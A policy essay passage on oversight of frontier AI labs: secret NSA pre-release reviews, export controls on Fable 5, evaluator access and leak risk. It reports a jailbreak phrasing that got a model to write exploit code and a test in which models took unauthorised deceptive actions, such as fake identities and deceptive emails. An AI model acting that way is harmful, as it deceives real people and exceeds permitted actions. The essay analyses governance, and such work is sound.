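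Regulators also have to know what a lab has before they can ask about it. Kwon and Casper point out that nuclear inspectors avoid this problem by working at the plant with live monitoring data, and that drug companies must submit detailed plans before a trial begins.

The labs have good reasons to keep some things confidential. A competitor could copy a training method, attackers could study a description of the safeguards to find ways around them, and a model that is good at hacking is worth stealing. Anthropic gave the first reason when it redacted METR's report. But these reasons are about competitors, criminals and spies, and don't explain why a lab should withhold the same information from an inspector who has a legal duty to keep it confidential.

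### What governments and outside testers see

By May 2026 five developers had agreed to let the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) review models before release. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined OpenAI and Anthropic that month, according to Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026).

President Trump's executive order of 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the NSA a larger role. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking abilities. Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order requires safeguards against leaks by insiders and does not authorise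 compulsory licensing.

Officials showed the detailed rules to leading companies on 4 August and did not plan to publish them. People who knew about the meetings described them to reporters the same day. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the rules cover closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but do not clearly define either phrase. A model under review would stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and the company would limit its employees' access. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release.

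A review triggered by a release date misses most internal use, because the lab may already have been using the model for months. A lab that meant to keep the model to itself would never trigger the review. The limits on employees are unusual in AI policy because they might interrupt internal work for 30 days, but the interruption would come only near the end of the period when outsiders know least.

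Several groups have objected to the secrecy of the rules themselves. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish them. Allen announced a lawsuit by the non-profit Protect Democracy to obtain records about them (*Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). The government answered with 132 pages, but Marcus thought they revealed the framework only "very partly" (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026). In October, Conner was still asking which models the framework covered and whether it stopped companies from sharing them with foreign governments (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026). Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, told reporters that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned".

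The NSA wanted more access to AI models than the order gave it. DiMolfetta (2026) notes in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the agency's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part. In December VandeHei reported that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows their release. According to the article, the administration has rejected or pulled back several. VandeHei compared this to "a secret regulatory regime" and could not fully explain why officials kept it quiet, but he mostly approved.

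VandeHei does not name the models or explain how the government can reject one under a voluntary scheme. Companies may comply because they remember what happened to Anthropic in June, or "rejected" may mean only that officials advised against a release and the company agreed.

Private evaluators have less influence. Some now get days instead of weeks to test a model, over a connection shared with other testers and with strict limits on use, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, told Axios that because access is voluntary, "you have to stay on their good side". Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research and is one of Stix's co-authors, thinks the check just before release is no longer the important one, because a misaligned model could do harm during training or internal tests. METR had much better access at Anthropic,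 where it spent 11 weeks, but it was also there by invitation.

Marshall's Ultra specialists were in a stronger position than AI evaluators, who may not get to test a lab's next model if they annoy the lab. The specialists worked inside a general's headquarters but belonged to the War Department, and they found that this made it easier to enforce the rules on officers who outranked them.

### The Fable 5 export controls

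Before Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and other testers together spent thousands of hours trying to get around its safeguards. On 12 June, the company received an export control directive that led it to shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. Officials gave no specific details of their concern in the letter, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

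The order also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees, which made it one of the few legal measures to cover a model's internal use. But it restricted staff by nationality rather than by use, so it didn't limit what American employees could do with the model.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government was alarmed because Amazon researchers had found a way to phrase requests so that Fable 5 identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic had already said that other public models could find the same flaws. It now reported that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the code. This is Anthropic's own account, and the company had an obvious interest in playing down the danger.

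Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick referred to an evaluation of "diversion risks", the danger that a product reaches people who should not have it.

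Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to help with the tests, and computing power for joint research. It had said on 12 June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent legal process, which this order did not follow. When the dispute ended, officials had more private access to Anthropic's models, but Congress had still passed no law governing how they used it.

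The warning came from Amazon, which could test Fable 5 because Anthropic had released it. If Anthropic had kept the model internal, no other company could have found the weakness. The government would have had to rely on its own testers and on what Anthropic's staff disclosed by choice.

### Rivals and overseers

Britain used the same rule to hide Ultra from Germany and from most of Parliament, and it never had to justify each separately. If MPs had debated Ultra, German intelligence could have read about it in the next day's newspapers. A lab can show a model to an inspector while hiding it from competitors, so it needs a separate reason to hide the model from its overseers.

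American officials tried both withholding the atomic bomb project from Congress and briefing a few of its members. In 1943 Harry Truman, then a senator investigating war spending, asked about the project's huge, unexplained plant in Washington state. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, asked him to stop, and he did. But in 1944 Stimson and other officials briefed a handful of congressional leaders from both parties, who then helped fund the project without a public debate. The leaks came from scientists and technicians who worked on the bomb, and there is no sign that these politicians leaked anything.

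The briefings protected the secret but gave Congress little control, because the few leaders who were briefed could hardly judge whether the bomb was worth $2 billion. An inspector of AI models needs more detail than those leaders received, but would have little use for much of what a competitor wants to know.

| Information | What a competitor could do with it | What an overseer could do with it |
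|---|---|---|
| Training method | Copy it | Little, in most cases |
| Model weights | Run the model | Test the model, without taking a copy |
| Test results | Learn how far behind it is | Judge whether the safeguards are strong enough |
| Accidents and near misses | Avoid the same mistakes | Check whether the lab controls its model |
| Number of models the government has blocked | Almost nothing | Judge how the government uses its power |

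Stix and colleagues recommend limited disclosure. Before staff started to use a powerful model, the lab would describe the model's abilities and test results in a system card and show it to cleared employees and relevant government agencies. In return, the government might offer the lab better security and access to energy.

Each inspector told about a hidden model is another person who might leak it, but the added risk seems small enough to accept in return for an independent check. Suppose that 400 people at a lab know about a model and 20 inspectors join them. If everyone is equally likely to leak, the risk rises by about 5 per cent, so a monthly chance of 1 per cent becomes 1.05 per cent. Competitors may well match the model before anyone leaks it.

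But an inspector who visits five labs knows the secrets of all five, and a foreign spy could find all the inspectors' reports at the agency that stores them. The NSA has lost valuable secrets before. In 2016 and 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that almost certainly came from the agency. The WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals in May 2017, used one of them.

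The labs told the government about their cryptographic findings in the summer, and VandeHei writes that they stayed secret for months. The model-review rules, however, reached the press on the day officials showed them to companies. The difference is probably partly due to motive. Many companies wanted to know how the rules would affect them, whereas anyone who leaked a way to attack widely used ciphers would have put their own bank account at risk.

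Inspectors can reduce the risk by testing a model on the lab's own computers and leaving with only their conclusions. Ultra liaison officers used much the same method when they waited for a general to finish reading and then took the paper away. This limits what a thief could steal from the inspectors' offices, but the inspectors can still remember what they saw.

Testing can also do harm without any leak. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute gave two models internet access and turned off important safeguards to see what the models could do. Nolan reports that they took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including creating fake identities on the software site GitHub and sending deceptive emails. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

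The NSA reviews models, but it also breaks into foreign networks and reads foreign messages. If a review turned up a new way to do either, the agency might prefer to keep the method for its own use, and would then have as much reason as the lab to say nothing. Cleared inspectors can keep a company's government informed, but the public still has to trust the inspectors. Congress's intelligence committees can question the NSA in closed session, though they are unlikely to ask about reviews they haven't heard of. The agency could at least publish how many models it has examined and how many it has held back, since neither number would help China build a model.
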